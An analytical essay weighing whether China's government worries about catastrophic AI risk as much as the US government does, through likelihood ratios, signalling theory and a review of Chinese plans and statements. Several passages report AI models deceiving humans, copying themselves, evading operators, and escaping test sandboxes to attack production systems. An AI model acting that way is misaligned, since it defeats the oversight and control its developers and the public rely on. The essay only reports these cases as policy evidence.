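# Is China's government as worried about catastrophic AI risk as the US government?

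## What does it mean to say China's government is as worried as America's?

On 24 September 2026, US President Donald Trump posted that he wanted to leave artificial intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Chinese President Xi Jinping stood beside him at the White House and spoke of always keeping AI development under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

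Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or lasting large-scale harm. This could happen through misuse, where people use AI for a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack, or through loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives an example of each that both countries could learn to test for: a model able to discover new pathogens, and a model that deliberately evades its human operator. A government can take one of these risks seriously and dismiss the other, so evidence that it worries about one doesn't tell us much about whether it worries about the other.

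Many people in American politics believe that Beijing does not take catastrophic AI risk seriously. A common reply, the symmetry argument, is that Washington's record is no better, especially since US policy turned toward AI dominance in 2025.

### The symmetry argument and its three versions

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Outsiders cannot see a government's worry. They infer it from documents, leaders' statements, agencies, laws, costly decisions and diplomacy.
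2. Whatever counts as evidence of worry in one government must count, by the same test, in the other.
3. By that test, the American evidence has Chinese counterparts that are, taken together, at least as strong.
4. So the evidence that Chinese officials worry about catastrophic AI risk is no weaker than the evidence that American officials do.

Premise 1 is nearly right. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, points out a partial exception, which is that officials who meet in person can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Premise 2 is hard to reject openly, though people break it all the time by crediting their own leaders' speeches and discounting a rival's. It requires asking the same question about a speech in Beijing and a speech in Washington, which is how much likelier the speech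 is from a worried government than from an unworried one. The answers can differ, so the two speeches need not carry equal weight. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and nearly all of the dispute is about whether it is true.

People also use the argument to make three different claims. The parity claim is that the Chinese evidence is at least as strong as the American evidence. The superiority claim is that the Chinese evidence is stronger. The consistency claim is that anyone who accepts the American evidence as showing concern must accept the Chinese evidence too.

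The consistency version is a weaker claim than it seems. Suppose, crudely, that evidence of concern were scored from 0 to 10, and that a reader calls a government worried if it scores at least 4. If the United States scores 7 and China 5, the reader has to call both worried, so consistency holds even though parity fails. If the United States scores 2 and China 1, the reader calls neither worried, and consistency holds again because the American evidence wasn't strong enough to accept. Consistency fails only when the threshold falls between the two scores, as it would if the threshold were 6 and the scores were 7 and 5.

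Suppose *A* and *C* are the strength of the American and Chinese evidence, and *t* is the reader's bar. The consistency version is then "if *A* ≥ *t*, then *C* ≥ *t*". This is weaker than parity (*C* ≥ *A*) for one fixed bar, but equivalent to parity if it holds for every possible bar.

The consistency and parity versions can both be true of two governments that are barely worried. Proving either version would show that a double standard is unfair, but not that anyone in power is worried. There is also no single scale for worry, because a government may be ahead in what its leaders say and behind in what its laboratories test, and there is no obvious way to weigh speeches against tests.

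### Who makes the argument, and against what

The claim that China is concerned about extreme AI risks is fairly new. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that for most of the preceding five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared this concern, but that by August 2024 there was "mounting evidence" that they did.

A year later Brian Tse turned that kind of evidence against American policy. Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, and *Time* published his essay on 13 August 2025. Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, set out to answer a slogan that he attributed to US policy and technology circles: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" His evidence included the following:

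- Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence without control of the brakes.
- Xi chaired a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks from AI.
- China's National Emergency Response Plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Regulators require safety assessments of generative AI before release, and had recently taken more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products off the market.
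- China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.
- Chinese technical papers on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, more than doubled in a year.

These items vary in how well they show *government* worry about *catastrophe*. The emergency plan is a state document that lists AI alongside disasters. Scientists wrote the papers, and the number of standards doesn't show how many address catastrophic risk rather than labelling or privacy. The 3,500 removals show that the regulator enforces its rules, but whether they show worry about catastrophe depends on what the products had done wrong. In his title, Tse demands that the United States catch up, which is closer to claiming that China is ahead than that the two countries are level. An opinion piece in *Nature* went further and called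 China the world leader in AI governance. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, argued in response that Beijing puts national advantage before safety.

The longest list of quotations comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, last updated on 13 October 2026, is an advocacy document. MIRI says openly that the thirteen entries are meant to demonstrate a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI, and all of them are favourable. Four record only scholars' views, and the same scientist, Yi Zeng, appears in three of those four. Another concerns China's AI safety association and its scientist leaders. The other eight quote or describe government positions. In three of these (a speech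 by Premier Li Qiang, the Foreign Ministry's governance initiatives and the Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both signed in 2023), the quoted passages mention cooperation and trustworthy AI but name no catastrophe.

ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that in mid-September China's Foreign Ministry complained about "fearmongering" in response to a call for slower AI development from Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic. MIRI's list, updated a month later, does not include this unfavourable evidence.

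None of this makes the quotations false, and some of them are striking. But MIRI's memo doesn't compile American statements alongside the Chinese ones, though a diligent researcher could probably find enough to fill a similar memo. The memo can therefore support a claim about what Chinese officials have said, but not a comparison with the US.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Much of the Chinese evidence contains the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal from Wuhan University to give "security" its own Chinese word, defines safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security as concerning the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. A driverless car that misreads the road has a safety problem, while one that a hacker has taken over has a security problem.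 In Chinese both are *anquan* risks, and engineers have to work out from context which one a document is about.

In AI policy, *anquan* has an even broader meaning. In Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding said that policy documents sometimes leave it unclear whether the word refers to human control over AI or to matters such as content and cybersecurity. The content concerns can be political. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of generative AI. The standards list 31 risks for developers to guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and call for them to test models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, refreshed every month. One set of sample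 questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a matter of "undermining national unity".

The ambiguity has led to disagreement over a pledge on AI *anquan* that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read it as a sign that developers in both countries saw a need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville pointed out that ten of the seventeen had helped write the CAC's standards, and concluded that the signatories probably understood *anquan* in the Party's sense, which puts political security first.

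Both readings may be partly right, because Chinese documents often combine the two meanings. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examined a framework from the standards committee TC260 in which "information content risks" appear near loss of control over AI and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Including political risks does not negate the concern about catastrophic ones, but the word *anquan* alone does not show which is meant. It appears 196 times in the Chinese policy texts analysed in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of word networks in US, EU and Chinese AI policy, and is the most connected term in the Chinese set. The count does not distinguish concern about a runaway model from concern about a forbidden opinion, so it does not show that Chinese AI policy revolves around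 safety, even though the study's table translates the word simply as "safety". The harm that a passage names is a better guide to its meaning.

English has a milder form of the same problem. Zhao's opening example is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials. When the Republican activist Amy Kremer called for AI "guardrails" in September 2026, she explained in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) that she meant protecting children, workers and national security. The meaning of "guardrails" in American statements therefore needs checking, as the meaning of *anquan* does in Chinese ones.

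### Who speaks for each government

In China the Communist Party stands above the state. Xi leads the Party, and the Politburo and its inner Standing Committee rank below him. Premier Li Qiang ranks second in the Standing Committee and heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which issues national plans and oversees the ministries. The Foreign Ministry presents China's position abroad. The CAC writes and enforces rules for online services and generative AI. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts more detailed texts, including the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. Local governments add their own measures. By early 2024, several cities and provinces with large technology industries had issued plans for advanced AI, some of which called for research on aligning it with human intentions.

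Some advisers and scientists have unusual access to these bodies. Several of them created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself abroad as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called its creation a significant victory for "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but treated the top leaders' attitude as a separate, open question.

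Authority is more divided in the United States. The president directs the executive branch, including the Commerce Department, and can issue executive orders. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Congress passes federal laws and controls federal spending. The fifty states also pass their own laws, and much of the American dispute over AI rules is about whether Congress should replace those laws with what Trump calls "one rulebook".

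These layers do not always agree, even within one administration. In the week when Trump publicly rejected guardrails, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Writers can therefore find American quotations to support whichever conclusion they prefer. Chinese officials rarely disagree in public, so the Chinese record looks more unified, though that may reflect either conviction or only discipline.

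A fair comparison therefore matches sources at the same level, such as Xi with Trump, or a TC260 framework with a US agency's technical guidance. Yi Zeng's warnings of human extinction are no more the Chinese state's position than Amodei's warnings are the White House's. A mismatched comparison can make China look worried, if it sets the country's most alarmed professor against Trump's posts, or careless, if it sets a Party slogan against a technical report from CAISI.

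### Why the comparison matters in Washington

American officials use China as a reason not to regulate AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to show certain advanced models to the government before release. The following week David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", warned against going further in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He said an "FDA for AI", which would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could make the United States lose a race it led by only six to nine months. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because China would overtake America, and Trump, in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), refused to put on "brakes" while his country was leading. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*,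 Garekar (2026) described Congress as too divided to act.

The argument that America should not regulate AI rests on three premises, which speakers tend to run together: China will not restrain its own AI, China will take the lead if America restrains itself alone, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of lightly regulated American AI. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) carried in full Trump's statement that China shared his position on AI. That statement would supply the first premise if it were true.

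Evidence of Chinese concern bears only on that first step. Other critics dispute the second. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. If that is right, America can adopt some safety rules without losing its lead, whatever Chinese officials think. Sacks's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead leaves much less room for such rules.

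Proof that Beijing is worried would not show that it will slow down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the American race strategy to members of the Biden administration who had become increasingly concerned about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. They thought it might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first, so they concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting there first. Chinese leaders who shared their alarm could reason the same way. Racing is therefore weak evidence that either government is unconcerned. The slogan Tse attacked can be wrong about what Chinese officials feel, and China may still not slow down.

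Some in China also discount American warnings about AI. Sheehan expects leaders who know nothing of the other side's tests and safeguards to assume that it is racing recklessly. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse to stop it both aim to contain China. On that reading, Amodei's alarm is a cover for rivalry. American sceptics similarly treat Xi's talk of human control as a diplomatic pitch.

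## What counts as evidence that a government is worried?

A leader who fears losing control of AI might give a speech about keeping it under human control, but so might a leader who has no such fear and wants to look responsible abroad. The speech is evidence of worry only to the extent that the first leader is more likely to give it. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the government is worried by its probability if the government is not. A ratio above 1 suggests worry, a ratio below 1 suggests its absence, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

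### Likelihood ratios, with invented numbers

Suppose a worried government would give such a speech with probability 0.8. An unworried one would give it with probability 0.5, since the speech is easy to give and pleases foreign listeners. A worried government is then 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely to give it. A reader who began at even odds that the government is worried should move to odds of 1.6 to 1, or about 62%.

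Now suppose the same government has no binding rule on dangerous AI models. Worried governments often fail to pass rules, because legislatures stall and companies lobby, so the absence might have probability 0.6 if the government is worried and 0.95 if it isn't. That ratio is 0.63. To combine the two items, the reader multiplies:

odds after = odds before × 1.6 × 0.63 ≈ odds before × 1.01

The reader is back at about 50%. Someone who had heard only about the speech would have stopped at 62%, and someone who had heard only about the missing rule would have stopped at 39%. (The multiplication assumes that the two items are independent: once we know whether the government is worried, the speech gives no further help in predicting the missing rule.)

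Nobody can measure these probabilities. If a reader thinks an unworried government would give the speech with probability 0.7, the likelihood ratio is only 1.14. But stating the numbers at least lets two people who disagree find which one they disagree about. The numbers for Beijing and Washington should differ only where a difference between the two systems, such as in how secretive they are, justifies it.

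### Six tests

Six questions help to estimate the ratio for a particular text or act.

1. Specificity: does it name a catastrophic risk, or only "safety"?
2. Seniority: how high does the speaker or document rank?
3. Binding force: does anyone have to obey it?
4. Cost: what does the government give up?
5. Audience: is it meant for people at home or for foreigners?
6. Duration: does it survive a new draft, a new leader or a new rivalry?

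Almost any government will endorse "trustworthy AI", so vague phrases have ratios close to 1. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has a usable rule for specificity. Its coders accepted any provision that addressed "CBRN uplift" (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) or loss of control, which included systems that recursively improve themselves. They rejected provisions that cite powerful new models as background and then regulate AI in general, since a document can mention catastrophe in its preamble and then deal only with labelling.

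The most authoritative Chinese source is often a document rather than a speech. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a guide published by the think tank RAND, gives the most weight to texts that the leadership approves collectively, such as Party Congress reports and five-year plans. A committee spends about a year drafting a congress's political report and receives several thousand suggested revisions. In the *People's Daily*, an editorial outranks a commentator article, which outranks an ordinary article. The *Global Times* ranks much lower. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites the analyst Alice Miller's view that it is a commercial paper and doesn't speak for the *People's Daily*, which controls it. Qi's *Global Times* article on American motives is therefore evidence of what some Chinese experts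 think, but only weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

The rank of a statement's source is easier to see in Washington than in Beijing, but it can mislead. A president's post comes from the top of the government but may reflect only a passing mood. A statute is better evidence about the government as a whole because it needs majorities in both houses of Congress.

Many sceptics of China look for binding rules as evidence of worry. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that American leaders will discount Premier Li Qiang's speeches while Chinese companies' safety and transparency practices remain poor. The post argues that binding Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, would show seriousness. That is a reasonable demand, but SB 53 is a state law, so applying the demand evenly would require the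 US government to show a federal rule too.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, left international declarations out of their comparison to focus on what each government tells its own people. This is a sensible default, but statements to foreign audiences can still be evidence, because breaking a public promise made abroad can embarrass a government. That embarrassment may be small, though. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking promises to an adversary. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", but think that officials who stress the same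 goals over many meetings provide some noisy evidence.

Patell and Guest also explain why duration matters. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's character stays fixed, but real governments change their personnel and aims. They call this problem "type shift". There are examples in both countries. Siddiqui and colleagues found that in 2024 TC260 included the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a draft safety standard, then removed it from a later draft. The most detailed American text they collected was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded. Each text is evidence that officials were worried when they wrote it, but much weaker evidence that the government is worried now.

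### When a cost is evidence

The cost test comes from research on how rival states judge one another. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, summarises the reasoning behind it: a state with good intentions or bad ones could perform an act that requires no sacrifice, so the act carries no credible information. In the terms used above, its likelihood ratio is 1. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* recounts a related distinction that Jervis made in 1970 between signals, which an actor can send easily, and "indices", which are behaviour too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A government's spending on its own testing laboratories is closer to an index than its speeches are.

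Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that will be painful to break, or sink costs by spending something now, as when a state mobilises troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, although he conceded that the logic doesn't seem to operate in every real case. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this distinction combines two separate questions, whether the cost comes now or later and whether it depends on what happens next, which together give four kinds of signal. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

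| Signal | When the cost falls | Can the government avoid or recover it? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its word | Public commitment to test models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Testing facilities; licensing of algorithms |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Continuing verification; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, at least partly | Investment in more interpretable models |

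Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. Tied hands, sunk costs and installments were no more convincing than a free signal when their cost was low, and became much more credible only when it was high. Reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low. The experiments measured what observers believe, which may differ from what they should believe, but they suggest that a token budget for AI safety will persuade few people in the other government.

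However, a high cost isn't enough to make a signal informative. Patell and Guest show why with sunk costs. An aggressive state on its way to dominance gains even more from calming its rivals than a restrained state does, so it would accept the same cost to look restrained, and the signal wouldn't distinguish the two.

The same problem arises with AI policy whenever a government has another reason to accept a policy's drawbacks. American export controls on advanced chips reduce American companies' sales, but a government that thought AI perfectly safe could still want to keep those chips from China. Chinese rules requiring developers to test models for forbidden political content take time and money to follow, but the government would impose them even if it cared only about political control. Neither policy is good evidence of worry about catastrophe unless it includes something the other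 motive can't explain, such as a test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

A government's statements can be evidence of worry even when it gives up nothing by making them. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a threatened state that can do more than back down or stand firm, such as arm itself or find new allies. In that model, such statements can change what an adversary believes. The paper is about threats between states, so the result doesn't transfer directly to warnings about AI, but it is a reason to treat an official speech as weak evidence of worry, with a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1.

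### Why repeated slogans count once

China's leadership settles on fixed phrases called *tifa*, often after internal debate. Officials then repeat them word for word to display loyalty, a practice called *biaotai*. Wang describes the result as a cycle of call and response.

This makes it easy to overcount evidence. Suppose Xi's use of a new phrase about controlling AI has a ratio of 1.6, and nine ministries repeat the phrase. A reader who treated these as ten independent pieces of evidence would raise 1.6 to the tenth power and get odds of 110 to 1. But the ministries would repeat the phrase whether or not anyone in them was worried, so each repetition has a ratio near 1 and the combined ratio stays near 1.6. The same applies when American cabinet members echo the president's phrases.

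Repetition is still evidence that the leadership has got its line accepted. When officials omit a phrase or use a competing one, Wang takes it as a possible sign of a dispute. New detail is better evidence of worry than repetition is. If a ministry turns the slogan into a test that a model can fail, it has done more than loyalty alone required.

Word counts have a similar weakness. *Anquan* appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, and many analysts concluded that it had become more important relative to other policies. Wang objects that a phrase's importance depends on its place in Party doctrine and how widely leaders accept it, and that its frequency in one document measures neither.

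### What silence shows

Worry inside the US government tends to leak, because officials talk to reporters, resign in protest and testify to Congress. Suppose that signs of worry would leak with probability 0.7 if the government were worried and 0.1 if it weren't, since one alarmed official can create a false impression. The probability of seeing no signs would then be 0.3 if the government were worried and 0.9 if it weren't. That likelihood ratio of 1/3 would lower a reader's estimate of the probability that the government is worried from 50% to 25%.

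In a closed system, leaks are rare whatever officials think. If the probability of a leak is 0.1 when the government is worried and 0.02 when it isn't, the probability of silence is 0.9 and 0.98 respectively. That ratio of 0.92 would lower a reader's estimate that the government is worried only from 50% to 48%. A leak would be strong evidence of worry in either country, because it is 7 times as likely from a worried government as from an unworried one in the open system, and 5 times as likely in the closed one.

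China's internal publications, called *neibu*, are a good reason to weigh evidence differently for China than for the US. Miller's *Valedictory* describes their content as relatively open and uncensored, while the Party controls what appears in public media. They include policy debate, and a vice president of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, called internal publication the most important way for the school's scholars to advise decision-makers. According to Wang, foreigners' access to Chinese archives and policymaking institutions has also shrunk under Xi. If Chinese officials have written frank assessments of runaway AI, foreigners have probably not read them.

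This excuse makes silence uninformative, but it doesn't make silence evidence of hidden worry, so a sceptical reader may remain sceptical. It also explains silence about private opinions much better than it explains a lack of public instructions. The Party announces its *tifa* because its officials have to carry them out. A leadership that wanted officials across the country to prepare for loss of control would have to tell them, and would probably do much of it in public. So if catastrophic risk were missing from the Party's main plans, that would be stronger evidence against worry than an absence of leaks is.

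The adjustment depends on secrecy, not nationality. Silence from a classified American weapons laboratory should get a ratio close to Beijing's 0.92.

### Earlier side-by-side comparisons

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements on extreme AI risks from both countries. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and followed a similar procedure for American statements, concentrating on policymakers and testimony to government bodies. Experts in both countries had expressed concern about loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. But the Chinese material included rules on politically forbidden content, while the American material included plans for the new AI Safety Institute, which had no formal Chinese counterpart at the time.

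The evidence about governments looks thin when the quotations are sorted by speaker, because none comes from a president, a premier or a minister. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety and security, four come from scientists and three from a single TC260 standard. Only one of those three concerns catastrophic risk. It is an instruction to providers to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Of the five American quotations, three come from members of Congress, one from Amodei and one from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

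Wasil and Durgin say they didn't mean their work to be systematic or comprehensive, and they looked only for statements that acknowledged the risks. A search like that would almost certainly find some alarming quotations in any country with thousands of officials and AI researchers, so finding them in China tells us very little about whether its government is worried. The quotations do refute the claim that nobody prominent in China discusses these dangers.

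Siddiqui and colleagues were more systematic. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and extracted 430 quotations, which they sorted by the risk or policy discussed. They rated the overlap between the two countries as strong on reliability and transparency to users, weak on privacy, and moderate on "dangerous capabilities", the category closest to catastrophic risk.

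Within that category, the American documents mentioned biological and chemical weapons more often than the Chinese sources did, and discussed self-replication and escape from human oversight much more widely. The Chinese sources showed some concern about both kinds of risk, but one state-linked institute that tested models for information on hazardous chemicals classified that information as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. The Biden order focused instead on how much AI adds to what a would-be attacker could already do with the internet.

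Two governments can describe a risk in the same words and both neglect it, so overlap doesn't show that either is worried. The sample is also uneven, with only 82 of the 241 Chinese quotations (34%) coming from Party or state documents, compared with 163 of the 189 American ones (86%) from the executive branch or Congress. Companies supplied almost half of the Chinese quotations. One of the two sources for government documents was a report on AI safety in China by Concordia AI, Tse's organisation, and using it may have tilted the sample towards Chinese texts that discuss safety. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not formally measure how consistently they had coded the quotations.

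These problems make the study a weak guide to how worried Beijing was, but it is still evidence that the two governments were not equally worried in early 2024, because the American government's texts were more specific about the gravest risks. It can't settle the question for 2026, since so much of the American material came from the Biden order. Newer research has moved to other questions. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites both comparisons, then examines how China could fit AI companies' safety policies into its emergency-response system.

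## What do Chinese official documents say about catastrophic AI risk?

Chinese authorities have published a good deal about AI risk since Siddiqui and colleagues gathered their documents in April 2024. These texts become more specific about catastrophe as they become less authoritative. The national plan names no catastrophic risk, while the text with the most detail on runaway AI is a non-binding document from a technical committee.

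### The Five-Year Plan and the Two Sessions

China's legislature and a national advisory conference meet every year in the Two Sessions. The 2026 meetings produced the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets domestic policy from 2026 to 2030. Five-year plans rank near the top of Wang's hierarchy of texts. They steer budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives, but don't bind companies the way laws do.

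*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from Tse's organisation Concordia AI, goes through all 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The previous plan only briefly mentioned AI safety technology. The new one calls for "full AI lifecycle risk management", with safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in language close to Xi's at the April 2025 Politburo session. It also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. But the only concrete risks the plan names are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". Concordia has argued for years that China takes AI safety seriously, so its newsletter would surely have reported any mention of pathogens or runaway models.

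The plan's omission of catastrophe is evidence against worry, since the plan is addressed to the officials who would have to prepare. Concordia's analysts defend the vagueness by arguing that general mechanisms suit a document that has to last five years. That is a fair point, but the drafters were specific elsewhere, naming swarm intelligence and more efficient training methods as technical priorities and discussing AI's effect on jobs in several sections. Suppose a worried leadership would leave catastrophe out of such a plan half the time, and an unworried one nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 0.56, which lowers the probability that the leadership is worried from 50% to about 36%. The plan's call for emergency response is only weak evidence of worry, since a large data breach or cyberattack would also justify it.

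The plan's main interest in AI is economic. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which aim to spread AI throughout society, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), an AI safety governance report from a think tank under the industry ministry. Many of the plan's phrases repeat the AI Plus text almost word for word. The head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The Chinese term can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, so the phrase doesn't prove that Beijing is pursuing human-level AI, but it doesn't suggest alarm either.

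The annual reports published alongside the plan are similar. Premier Li Qiang's Government Work Report was the first to call for "improving AI governance". Li also called for faster adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and praised Chinese open-source models. The economic planner promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, in nearly the same words as the year before.

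Individuals at the meetings were blunter. Qi Xiangdong, a delegate who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control. His company might hope to sell protection against that danger. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed in the *People's Daily* that several departments jointly run an emergency system for AI, with regular drills. Both men were making proposals to the government, which shows that the idea was respectable in official circles but not that the leadership had adopted it. In September 2026, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, said Chinese policymakers had until then focused on immediate harms such as deepfakes and dangers to children, which fits the plan's examples.

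### The emergency plan and the arms control white paper

The AI safety entry in the National Emergency Response Plan looks more like preparation for disaster than anything else on Tse's list. The plan's readers are the Chinese officials who would have to respond, so there is little reason to suspect a diplomatic gesture. But the word *anquan* is again too broad to show which emergencies the plan means. An AI emergency could be a model that copies itself across the internet, but it could also be a failed hospital system or a flood of fake videos during a riot. The 2025 study of how China might bring AI companies' own safety policies into its emergency system treated this as work still to be done, which suggests that the entry had not yet given companies a defined part in the response. The entry is better evidence that officials expect AI to cause emergencies than that they expect a catastrophe.

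On 27 November 2025, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control in Chinese and English. White papers explain the government's position but aren't binding. This one described the risks at the intersection of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, it appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters don't mention risks from AI.

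That selection is strange if the dangers were ranked by how many people they could kill, because a pathogen spreads while a chemical attack stays mostly where it starts. The most likely explanation is that China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to it for diplomatic reasons. Other Chinese government bodies had already mentioned AI's biological and nuclear risks, so Beijing was aware of them despite the omission. The passage on military AI calls for human control over weapon systems, which a government could demand purely out of fear of accidental war.

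### The cyberspace regulator's warning of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Chinese media reported that the CAC had identified five AI risks, including "extreme" loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. According to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, gave the warning to a state television reporter at a press conference for National Cybersecurity Week, not in a regulation or policy paper.

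She said that several technology giants, which she didn't name, had recently disclosed incidents in which models under safety evaluation escaped their sandboxes (sealed test environments), evaded safety limits and attacked real production systems. She concluded that the risk of extreme loss of control called for high vigilance. By then the public cases included both American and Chinese models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July and the escape of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from a British test environment in August.

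Wang Lihong's warning about biology was much weaker than the headline version suggests. She said that AI lowers the barrier to entry in fields of "high ethical risk", such as biology and genetics, and could lead to breaches of research ethics. She listed this risk between illegal online content and job losses. Such breaches could include engineering a pathogen, but also an unauthorised gene-editing experiment, and she did not mention weapons, terrorists or epidemics. Her fifth risk was "technological hegemony", under which she accused certain countries of inventing test reports to smear other countries' models. She treated failed safety tests as a warning elsewhere in the list but as a smear here, which leaves some doubt about how she would treat bad results for a Chinese model.

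Two weeks later a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk of AI helping to make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China took AI's risks very seriously, wanted measures against loss of control and had just released a new safety framework. His answer, printed in 第一财经's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), did not mention biology or weapons. Spokesmen often avoid questions, so his answer is weak evidence of what specialists in the ministries believe. But Beijing did not take an easy opportunity to state a concern that one of its own committees had put in writing two years before.

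### Who stands behind the AI Safety Governance Framework

That committee is TC260, which has issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It developed the latest version, released on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance with a state cyberspace research academy, the CAC's own data and technology centre, other research institutes and companies, according to the state news agency's announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In English-language state media, however, Lin (2025) credited version 2.0 to "the Chinese government" in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) does the same for version 3.0.

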